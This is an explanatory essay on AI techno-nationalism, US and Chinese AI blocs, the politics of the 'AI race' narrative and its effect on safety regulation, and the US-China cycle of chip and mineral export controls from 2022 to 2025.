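# Techno-nationalist economic blocs and the risks of AI development

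## Techno-nationalism, economic blocs and races: the terms and the argument

Two groups of states have formed around artificial intelligence. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains that began in December 2025, and China leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Many governments also describe AI development as a race between nations. Some analysts fear that calling it a race pushes states into rival economic blocs and national AI research. They also fear that this separation raises catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death, great-power war or permanent loss of human control over AI. Others think AI development would be safer if a strong allied bloc were ahead of its rivals. Several terms in this dispute are older than AI policy, and both sides use them loosely.

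### From techno-nationalism to AI nationalism

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological capacity, and that the state should therefore build that capacity and keep it from rivals. *The Review Article on Technonationalism*, a 2022 preprint by Park, credits the American economist Robert Reich with the first use of the term, in 1987. Reich was responding to the proposed sale of Fairchild, an American chipmaker that supplied components for military computers and communication systems, to the Japanese electronics firm Fujitsu. The Defense Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the Central Intelligence Agency all pressed the White House to stop the sale, arguing that the United States should not depend on Japanese semiconductors, and Fairchild called it off. Reich meant the term as a criticism. In his subtitle, quoted in *Semiconductors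 at the Intersection of Geoeconomics, Technonationalism, and Global Value Chains*, he complained that Americans were "misconstruing the problem and advancing the wrong solutions".

The buyer in 1987 came from an allied country. A state that wants its own capacity can act against its allies as readily as against its enemies, so techno-nationalism does not by itself produce blocs. It can just as well lead every state to seek self-sufficiency.

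Later scholars defined the word more fully. Park names Richard Samuels as the first to develop it into a concept. Samuels studied Japan and described a belief that technology is fundamental to national security, and that the state must therefore bring foreign technologies under domestic control, spread them through the economy and nurture the capacity to make new ones. Ostry and Nelson (1995), in *Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, used the word more broadly, to describe how industrial states such as the United States, France, Japan and Germany favoured their own high-tech firms and came into conflict as a result. Park objects that this broader use leaves out the security motive, so little separates techno-nationalism from ordinary protectionism. The objection seems right. A subsidy for a chip factory is techno-nationalist if the government pays it because foreign supply is dangerous,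 but ordinary industrial policy if the government wants the jobs. Ministers usually give both reasons, so the label is a matter of degree.

Techno-globalism is the opposite view, that technology, capital and skill cross borders so easily that a country gains more from open trade, foreign investment and shared research than from guarding its own. The Brookings Institution's summary of Ostry and Nelson's book gives the economic reasoning. Competitors now catch up quickly, so a firm has less time to earn back its research spending and can only do so by selling and investing in foreign markets. Governments that close their markets to protect domestic firms therefore risk trade and subsidy wars that leave those firms worse off.

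The investor Ian Hogarth's 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* extended the older idea of techno-nationalism to AI. He predicted that progress in machine learning would force governments to act because it threatened to upset employment and national wealth, the military balance, and the pace of science. He also listed the measures a state could take, roughly from the most to the least often used. The more common ones were funding research, setting favourable standards, subsidising venture capital, investing in companies and buying from them. The rarer ones were blocking foreign takeovers, investment and partnerships, and finally nationalising the leading companies. Hogarth expected the rarer measures to become more common. He also expected competition between states to shorten the time to AI of general human ability. He called nationalism "a dangerous path", but thought that smaller countries such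 as Britain should protect their own AI companies for a while so as to have a say later.

Officials tend to prefer the term "AI sovereignty", which suggests self-determination. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, rejects it because the policies serve the nation first and can hurt others, intentionally or not. Some of them fit what the economist Joan Robinson in the 1930s called beggar-thy-neighbour policies, which benefit one nation at the expense of the rest. Aaronson cites American limits on China's access to chips, personal data and capital as an extreme case. She adds that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies. Those that have are mostly rich and already strong in AI, chiefly the United States, China and the European Union. If a few states drive the separation into blocs, their motives matter far more than worldwide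 attitudes.

### Competition, race, arms race

Strategic competition is rivalry between states over relative power. It need not end, and a state can do well in it without being first at anything in particular. A race has a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first. Race framing means describing AI development as a race between nations that one side will win and the others will lose. An arms race is a narrower term for rivals building up weapons in response to each other.

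Political writing often doesn't keep these three terms separate. An essay from the AI Now Institute treats "arms race" rhetoric as the main form of AI nationalism, and quotes the US National Security Commission on AI, which wrote in 2021 that "we must win the AI competition". The word "win" presents that competition as a race.

Scholars use the term "arms race" more carefully. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many of these works instead describe a "technology race" that may include an arms race in military applications. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) likewise compared AI to the combustion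 engine or electricity, which enable many other technologies, rather than to a particular weapon.

The choice between "competition" and "race" implies a forecast about AI, which speakers rarely spell out. If AI is like electricity, which no country won, then what matters is how well a country uses it over decades, and a lead of a few months is worth little. "Race" suits those who expect the first state with AI far beyond human ability to dominate all the others, and who may therefore think a few months' lead justifies almost any risk.

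### Decoupling and blocs

Decoupling is the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and research ties between two economies. A government can also reduce only selected dependencies, which many officials call de-risking. For example, it might screen takeovers in a few industries or find a second supplier for one mineral, and leave the rest of its trade alone. The range of selected dependencies can gradually grow, however. *Taming Techno-Nationalism* (van Manen, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve sensitive technologies for the Dutch government's use, including AI, big data, robotics, sensors, chemical technologies and advanced materials. A government that guarded all twelve against one rival would formally still be de-risking, but its restrictions would affect a large part of a modern economy.

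An economic bloc is a group of states that trade, invest and share technology on better terms with each other than with outsiders, and raise common barriers to some outsiders. Military alliances and standards clubs look similar. Alliance members promise to defend one another, but can each trade with whomever they like. Club members agree on technical or safety rules, which outsiders can often adopt without joining.

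One kind of grouping can grow into another. NATO is an alliance, but van Manen and colleagues note that Article 2 of its treaty provides for economic cooperation, and they suggest using it to coordinate which foreign vendors may supply critical infrastructure. Hatz describes a proposed safety club called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. Withholding those inputs would turn the club into something close to a bloc, and Hatz notes the standing criticism that such arrangements divide the world into states with the technology and states without it.

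Five tests help to tell a bloc from its neighbours.

| Test | Evidence for a bloc | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive membership | Members choose who joins, and joining rules out the rival group | Any state may sign, and some belong to both groups |
| Better access for members | Members get chips, computing power, investment or models on terms that outsiders cannot get | Members sign a declaration and trade as before |
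| Common barriers to outsiders | Members apply the same controls or tariffs to the same outsiders | One member restricts trade and the others do not follow |
| Dependence on a leader | Members could not replace the leader's supplies for years | Members have other suppliers, or supply one another |
| Separate technical standards | Products or safety certificates from one group do not work, or do not count, in the other | Both groups follow the same international standards |

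The first three tests follow from the definition. The other two measure how tightly a bloc holds together, and a group can be a bloc without meeting them. The European Union passes the first three easily. It has a customs union, and van Manen and colleagues note that only the EU, not its member states, can legislate on that union and on trade. However, no single member supplies something the others cannot do without, and the EU's technical rules are distinctive but not closed, since other countries often copy them.

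It would be harder for an AI bloc to do without a leader. Hogarth quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who predicted that countries without large AI companies would have to bargain with whichever of the United States or China supplied most of their software, and would become its economic dependents. Exclusive membership may be the harder criterion for an AI bloc to meet. Alayande and Turobov (2024), in *Technological progress and the new industrial policy*, observed that governments were turning from worldwide agreements on AI to deals between two or three states, which may be the start of blocs. But their examples include Singapore, which had made agreements with both the United States and China.

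### The supply chain and where it can be cut

AI systems depend on a long supply chain, which a state can cut at almost any stage. The chain starts with minerals, and Park describes China as having a tight grip on critical raw materials. Chip factories need specialised equipment, design software and licensed designs, and Park finds that the United States controls the most strategic points here. Alayande and Turobov trace chipmaking through the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Finished chips go into data centres, whose operators often rent out computing power, so a government can block either chip shipments or rentals. Developers use that computing power to train models. A company can refuse foreign customers access to a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Every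 stage also needs researchers, and states can restrict them through visa rules, hiring bans or secrecy. Hogarth guessed in 2018 that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of the field. A chokepoint is a stage controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. States usually exploit chokepoints through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, services or knowledge abroad.

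Different states hold different chokepoints, so they can hurt each other but cannot easily supply themselves. This is the main reason to expect blocs rather than self-sufficient nations. Van Manen and colleagues judge that even the Netherlands, with its strong research base, will never be fully self-sufficient in sensitive technologies. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on chip policy, finds governments subsidising both "reshoring", which brings production home, and "friend-shoring", which moves it to friendly countries. Friend-shoring on a large scale amounts to forming a bloc.

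### The security dilemma

Each of these cuts can look defensive to the state that makes it and hostile to the state it hurts. Scholars of international politics call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another state less secure, and the other responds in kind.

In the semiconductor dispute between China and the United States, for example, each government could describe its own steps as precautions, but those steps gave the other a reason to respond. In 2014 China, which bought most of its chips abroad, set up a 138 billion yuan fund to build its own chip industry. American officials came to see China's drive for advanced technology as a national security threat, and from 2018 federal agencies imposed export controls on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Later controls covered advanced AI chips. Alayande and Turobov report that by 2024 China was increasing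 its financial support for leading AI firms.

Calling the rivalry a security dilemma is open to challenge, because the term strictly applies only when both sides mainly want safety. China has declared the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American strategists speak openly of keeping their country's lead. If both states want to lead, their aims conflict, and reassurance would not remove that conflict. Most rivalries probably combine a security dilemma with a conflict of aims, and the balance between them determines how much restraint by either side would help.

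### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument that techno-nationalist blocs make AI more dangerous can be put as a chain:

1. Governments frame AI competition as a race.
2. The framing moves states toward economic blocs and national AI research.
3. Blocs and national research change the conditions under which people build AI: how fast they work, how much they spend on safety, what they share and whom they fear.
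4. The changed conditions raise catastrophic risk.

Each premise can fail independently of the others. The first fails if leaders talk of a race at home while their policies follow some other logic. The second fails if states would have built the same blocs anyway, to protect jobs or to avoid shortages. The officials who opposed the Fairchild sale in 1987, for example, argued that depending on Japanese chips was dangerous. The third is doubtful if companies set the pace whatever governments do; when Hogarth wrote, states were spending far less on AI than the largest technology firms were. Someone can accept the first three premises and still deny the fourth, because a bloc with a secure lead could slow down and take care without losing that lead.

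The four premises are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, supposing that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. But if one premise is false, the others can still describe real dangers. If blocs formed for reasons unconnected with race talk, the second premise would be false, but the third and fourth would matter as much as before. Changing how politicians talk about AI would then do little to help.

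## Whether there is an AI race, and how the claim affects safety rules

American politicians of both parties say their country is in an AI race with China. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to "beat China in the AI race" by sparing developers heavy regulation. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI it will "fall behind everywhere". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, collect many such statements and reject the idea behind them, mainly because they see no finish line. Whether they are right depends on which race a speaker means. People use the word for efforts to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability, to get AI into wide use, and to put it to military use.

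### Three contests called a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would go far beyond that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence if AI systems helped build better AI systems, which then did the same. The first state to reach superintelligence might then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to dominate the world completely. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who want to race seldom use that phrase. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority".

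This race can be won for good only if the winner can stop the others from catching up. Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone could, because knowledge about AI spreads so fast. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Competitors had learned from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They also expect limits on hardware and electricity to slow self-improving AI, so a rival could catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. In their view a state could win for good only by conquering its rival,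 destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. But people who fear losing the race are afraid of exactly that, and the argument shows that a lasting victory would take force or the threat of it more than it shows that such a victory is impossible.

Several American companies are openly trying to build AGI. In The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson writes that a few companies are in an arms race with each other while Washington and Beijing are in another. It is much less clear that either government is racing to build AGI. A commission that advises Congress recommended a state AGI programme in 2024, but the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and the American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall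 and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that the government is not racing consistently.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) saw other signs that no such race was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download the weights of many leading models. This is good evidence that governments were not racing, but weaker evidence about companies, which can race on private money without their governments taking part.

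In the race for adoption, countries compete over how widely people and businesses use their AI. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China’s", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The US and Chinese governments are clearly competing for adoption, but a lead in it is a share of a market, which a country can gain one year and lose the next. Arbel and Tokson add that AI products have few network effects, meaning they don't become much more useful to each customer as others join, so an early leader has trouble locking customers in. Smaller states have even less need to come first. Freely available models have kept catching up with the leaders within months, and *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, concludes that these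 states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building a leading model.

American officials talk most openly about speed in the contest over military AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that AI be added to a range of military systems because "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the goals people intend. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though the later figure was still only about 0.2 percent of its whole request. Neither side will ever finish acquiring military AI. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, concluded that there was no AI arms race, but warned that armed forces that believed in one might test too little and deploy unsafe systems.

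The history of nuclear weapons can support either side. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observes that it mattered greatly who built the atomic bomb first during the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. On this reasoning, calling AI a race also requires believing that AI will be a more important weapon than nuclear arms and that the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

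A government's definition of winning also affects what it should do. If it expects to fight a war with AI weapons, it has reason to guard its best systems even from friendly third countries, where a rival's spies or chip smugglers might get at them. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* contrasts this with an economic view of the race, in which AI is more like oil than nuclear weapons. A government that wants the world to depend on its technology, as Sacks did, has reason to sell it widely.

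Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore separates the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and of a race that somebody wins. Rhetoric can turn people against cooperation and safety rules, and may start the race it describes. In an actual race, developers may skimp on safety and states may come closer to conflict. A victory would raise the problem of how the winner used its power. Ó hÉigeartaigh's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "What if race is won?" among the concerns about a race to AGI, alongside safety and the fair use of the technology.

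### How the story of a race took hold

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's government announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the same year Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) found that view commonplace in capitals. A 2017 Pentagon report, which the AI Now Institute quotes, warned that the United States could lose its technological superiority if it let China have the same technologies at the same time. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep pace, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

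The Altman story appears in the Transformer article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who based much of the article on a 2026 study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on how technology companies have used the China race narrative. The account covers 2017 to 2026 and draws on newspaper advertisements, company papers, essays, testimony to Congress and comments on government plans. The speakers wanted different things depending on their business. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The heads of the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the Chinese threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and both firms won large contracts. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's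 AI plan and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data.

Some people who promoted the story of a race had no product to sell. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, several people around President Biden came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. These beliefs came partly from researchers who worried about global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with the same worry, funded two of the think tanks that shaped them. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, so Liu was criticising an organisation that pays for the publication. She also accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. Her evidence shows who told the story and who gained from it, but not how many officials would have believed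 it anyway.

Some scholars give more weight to the state. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as key to national security and ideological competition because the same systems have civilian and military uses. The 2017 Pentagon report fits this account, since the Defense Department had its own reasons to worry about Chinese technology. Official fear and commercial interest probably reinforced each other. Companies found that warnings about China got attention, and officials heard from technical experts that the danger was real.

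Officials have also used the race story to justify opposite policies. Biden's used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Trump's used it to justify selling American technology as widely as possible. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model developers, wants tighter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. If the same story can justify both policies, it can't explain either on its own. People's interests, and their beliefs about how near AGI is, must explain much of which policy they favor.

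### What China is aiming for

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, argues that the idea of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The main evidence is the Chinese government's own publications. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

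The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu considers the wording cautious and notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application more than a leap beyond human ability. Still, a government with no interest in AGI could have left the subject out, as the drafters of the AI+ plan did.

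Spending is consistent with the documents. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place. Liu calls doing so a necessary condition for any serious state-led attempt at AGI.

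The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and their models have stayed close enough behind the American ones to make talk of a contest believable. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, then trained their own models on the answers. If so, they badly want the most advanced capabilities. But none of this shows that Beijing directs them, and a company that trains on a leading model's answers can stay close behind without being able to overtake it.

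China may also have no choice but to concentrate on adoption. The Hudson Institute, a think tank in the United States that favours preserving the American lead, cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while China's Huawei will produce the equivalent of between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as many. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that the shortage of advanced chips is the main limit on their ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power they can't get.

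The two camps agree that China is short of chips but disagree about what it would do if the shortage ended. More chips would mean more AI in factories and hospitals if China has a settled preference for adoption, but could mean a real attempt to reach AGI first if it focuses on adoption only because chips are scarce. Official documents written during the shortage can't settle this. Beijing's actions as domestic chip production grows will be better evidence, especially if it starts to direct chips toward one or two laboratories.

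China's military is clearly interested in AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as a coming form of war. Published economic plans would not reveal a secret military programme, and Rendall and colleagues claim only that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence in public. However, a secret attempt at superintelligence would be harder to run than many other secret weapons projects because it would need a large share of China's small supply of chips.

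Beijing's language may be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. When the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its new official name for AI, but the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune.

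On the public evidence, China is competing hard for adoption and developing military AI, and some of its companies want AGI. Nobody has produced good evidence of a state race to superintelligence, but the writers who point this out are not fully independent of one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and, with Rendall, the 2026 paper. Both works rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for their reading of China.

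### The race argument against safety rules

American companies used the race argument against regulation well before anyone proposed safety rules for advanced AI. The AI Now Institute has traced its use in disputes over competition law and data privacy, and in demands for public funding for AI development. The institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that merging economic and security goals in the name of an arms race is a critical asset for American AI companies because it earns them their government's patronage.

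In 2024 California's legislature took up SB 1047, the first American proposal to require AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Legislators passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in his veto message that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how risky their uses were. The campaign may have made a veto easier, but the governor gave a different reason, and the companies would have opposed the bill anyway because of its cost to them.

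The federal record is a better test, because two presidents in a row accepted the race story. Biden's advisers believed it intensely, and Axios reported in January 2025 that every conversation with his senior officials came back to China. Yet Biden had ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and Sacks defended the decision by saying Biden had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, so they had less reason than Biden's to think a few months could decide everything, but they still removed the rules. Believing in a race does not seem to be enough to make a government drop safety rules, and a government may drop them without believing in the most extreme version of the race.

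Sacks's remark also leaves out China's own regulation of AI companies. Since 2023, China has required many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the government, so Chinese companies face delays too. These rules are largely about political content, however, and don't show that China would accept strict tests for catastrophic risk.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In it, the administration calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI and speeding up government purchases, especially by the military. Vice President JD Vance has argued more starkly that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control.

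The administration's allies in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. A technology lobbyist argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America in its race with China, and advertisements carried a similar message. On 1 July 2025, about three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposed moratorium. Senators had several reasons, including protecting existing state laws on children's safety. Even so, the vote shows that citing competition with China is not always enough to get a measure through Congress.

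States continued to pass AI laws. In September 2025, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law. Opponents could have used the race argument against each of these laws, and all three still passed. But SB 53 requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have, so the argument may have helped to weaken California's rules.

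The race claim has kept more of its influence in the White House. The administration postponed an order on AI safety in May 2026, though it may have had other reasons. Trump's statements in September 2026 are clearer evidence. As several heads of AI companies called for caution, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Associated Press reported that he also promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

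The argument can be sound in principle, because a rule that binds only American companies puts them at some disadvantage, which might matter if the country's lead were short and very valuable. Whether it does matter depends on how many weeks a safety test takes and how long the lead is, and the politicians and lobbyists who invoke China rarely give either figure. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth something, but they object that race talk turns a modest benefit into an absolute requirement, so that officials stop weighing costs against benefits as they do for medicines or cars.

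### Whether talk of a race can start one

A more serious objection to describing AI development as a race is that the description could create one. The essays in an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warn that the framing is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate. Arbel and Tokson argue that the metaphor alone can set off a security dilemma, in which one country invests more because it believes it is in a race, and the other country's response then provides the evidence of a race that was missing at the start.

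For this to work, leaders would have to prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think they should, because a country that races without a rival could still lose control of its AI. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race by both sides at 3, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the rival will race. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p, so racing is the better choice when p is above 0.4. A government that puts p at 30 percent would hold back, but it would race if hostile talk from the rival raised its estimate to 50 percent.

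If the government instead gives racing alone a value of 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and neither friendly nor hostile talk changes that. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, and that its makers could control it, may well see the choice this way. So whether the claim of a race is self-fulfilling depends on how dangerous leaders think AI itself is, and rhetoric has the most effect on governments that fear both the technology and the rival.

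Leaders would also have to treat the other side's talk as a guide to its conduct. Some evidence suggests that they do. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. One Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening sentence made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The theory predicts this effect, but the evidence is one person's remark, reported second-hand. The evidence from Washington is better. China's 2017 plan alarmed American officials, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 brought new calls for deregulation. But those were reactions to a government plan and a working product, from which a rival can learn more than it can from a slogan.

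Ordinary lobbying could explain many of the same policies. Companies opposed privacy rules, competition law and state regulation for commercial reasons, and China gave them an argument that appealed to both parties. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks said of Washington. If she is right, the race narrative could help lobbyists win fights they would otherwise lose, even if they don't believe it. The Senate's vote against the moratorium suggests that the argument doesn't always work.

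Trump's refusal to slow AI development in September 2026 is harder to explain by lobbying alone, because Amodei had asked the industry to slow down and Altman had agreed with him. Not every company wanted a slowdown, and the government had its own economic and military reasons to press on. But if companies had just been using the race story to get what they wanted from Washington, a request from two of the leading ones should have carried more weight. By then, politicians may have been repeating the story on their own, or the security concerns may have been real from the start. If either explanation is right, the companies can't end the race talk just by dropping it.

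The effects of race rhetoric are also hard to separate from those of the policies that accompany it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies at the centre of the rivalry, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each tightening of technology controls leads China to seek leverage of its own. Chinese officials can't dismiss a chip shortage as politics, as they can a speech about dominance. If the United States and China do end up racing, trade restrictions will probably have done more to cause it than rhetoric.

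## How trade controls push states to separate their AI supplies

A government that cuts off a rival's supplies gives the rival a reason to stop depending on it, and makes other customers wonder whether they will be next. After a few rounds of restrictions, the two economies can end up more separate than either government planned. Since 2022 the United States has limited China's access to AI chips, and China has limited American access to minerals that chipmakers need. By December 2026 both governments had paused or reversed several of these limits.

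### How a hub becomes a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that international networks seldom make countries equally dependent on each other. They were responding to many scholars' earlier hope that trade would discourage coercion because both countries lose from a quarrel. A bank choosing a messaging service for payments, for example, gets the most from the one other banks already use, so new members keep joining that service, and in time most of the traffic passes through a few hubs.

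A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see into every cell. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies gained both powers through SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it hard for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

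A state can use its authority over a hub only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the companies running it. The United States has both for chips. Its export law covers goods made abroad with American software or machinery, which almost every advanced chip factory uses. Officials in Washington can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order. The law also applies directly to Nvidia, an American company that designs most of the world's AI chips.

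The theory fits China's control over minerals less well. According to International Energy Agency figures reported by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, China is the dominant refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Buyers use Chinese refineries because they are large and cheap, not because of a network effect. Other countries could build their own if they accepted higher prices and waited some years. Until then, a missing mineral can stop a production line just as a missing chip can.

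### The cycle of control and counter-control

Once a state has used a chokepoint, the dispute tends to go through four steps.

1. The first state cuts off a supply, usually citing its own security.
2. The target pays for substitutes, even costly or inferior ones, and looks for a chokepoint of its own.
3. A security dilemma sets in, and each government answers the other's controls with more of its own.
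4. Both governments press third countries to comply, because a control fails if the goods can arrive through someone else.

Each round of trade controls makes the next one easier. As the target finds substitutes, it buys less from the state that imposed the controls, so both states have less to lose from another dispute.

The second step can also stop the cycle. If the target finds a strong enough chokepoint, the first state may decide that another round would hurt too much. Both states may then hold back as long as neither has a substitute for what the other supplies. This is a kind of deterrence, and it gives both a reason to look for substitutes in the meantime.

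### Chips and minerals, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines, saying that China could use them to modernise its armed forces. A year later it tightened the rules, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The new rules dropped a test of how fast chips exchange data with one another and added one of performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area, so they covered weaker chips. They also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop companies from passing chips on to China.

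The fourth step of the cycle began almost at once. Japanese and Dutch companies make many of the machines that chip factories need, so American rules alone would have left a gap in the controls. The Cairo Review reports that Washington drew both countries into the dispute against their will, and that they were still resisting some of its demands in 2025.

China responded by restricting mineral exports. From August 2023 its exporters needed a licence to ship gallium, used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. Gallium prices rose sharply and buyers hurried to find other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). In December 2024 the Biden administration extended its controls across much of China's chip industry. A day later China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and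 superhard materials to the United States. China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and mines 36 percent of its antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A gallium ban is therefore much harder to get around than an antimony ban.

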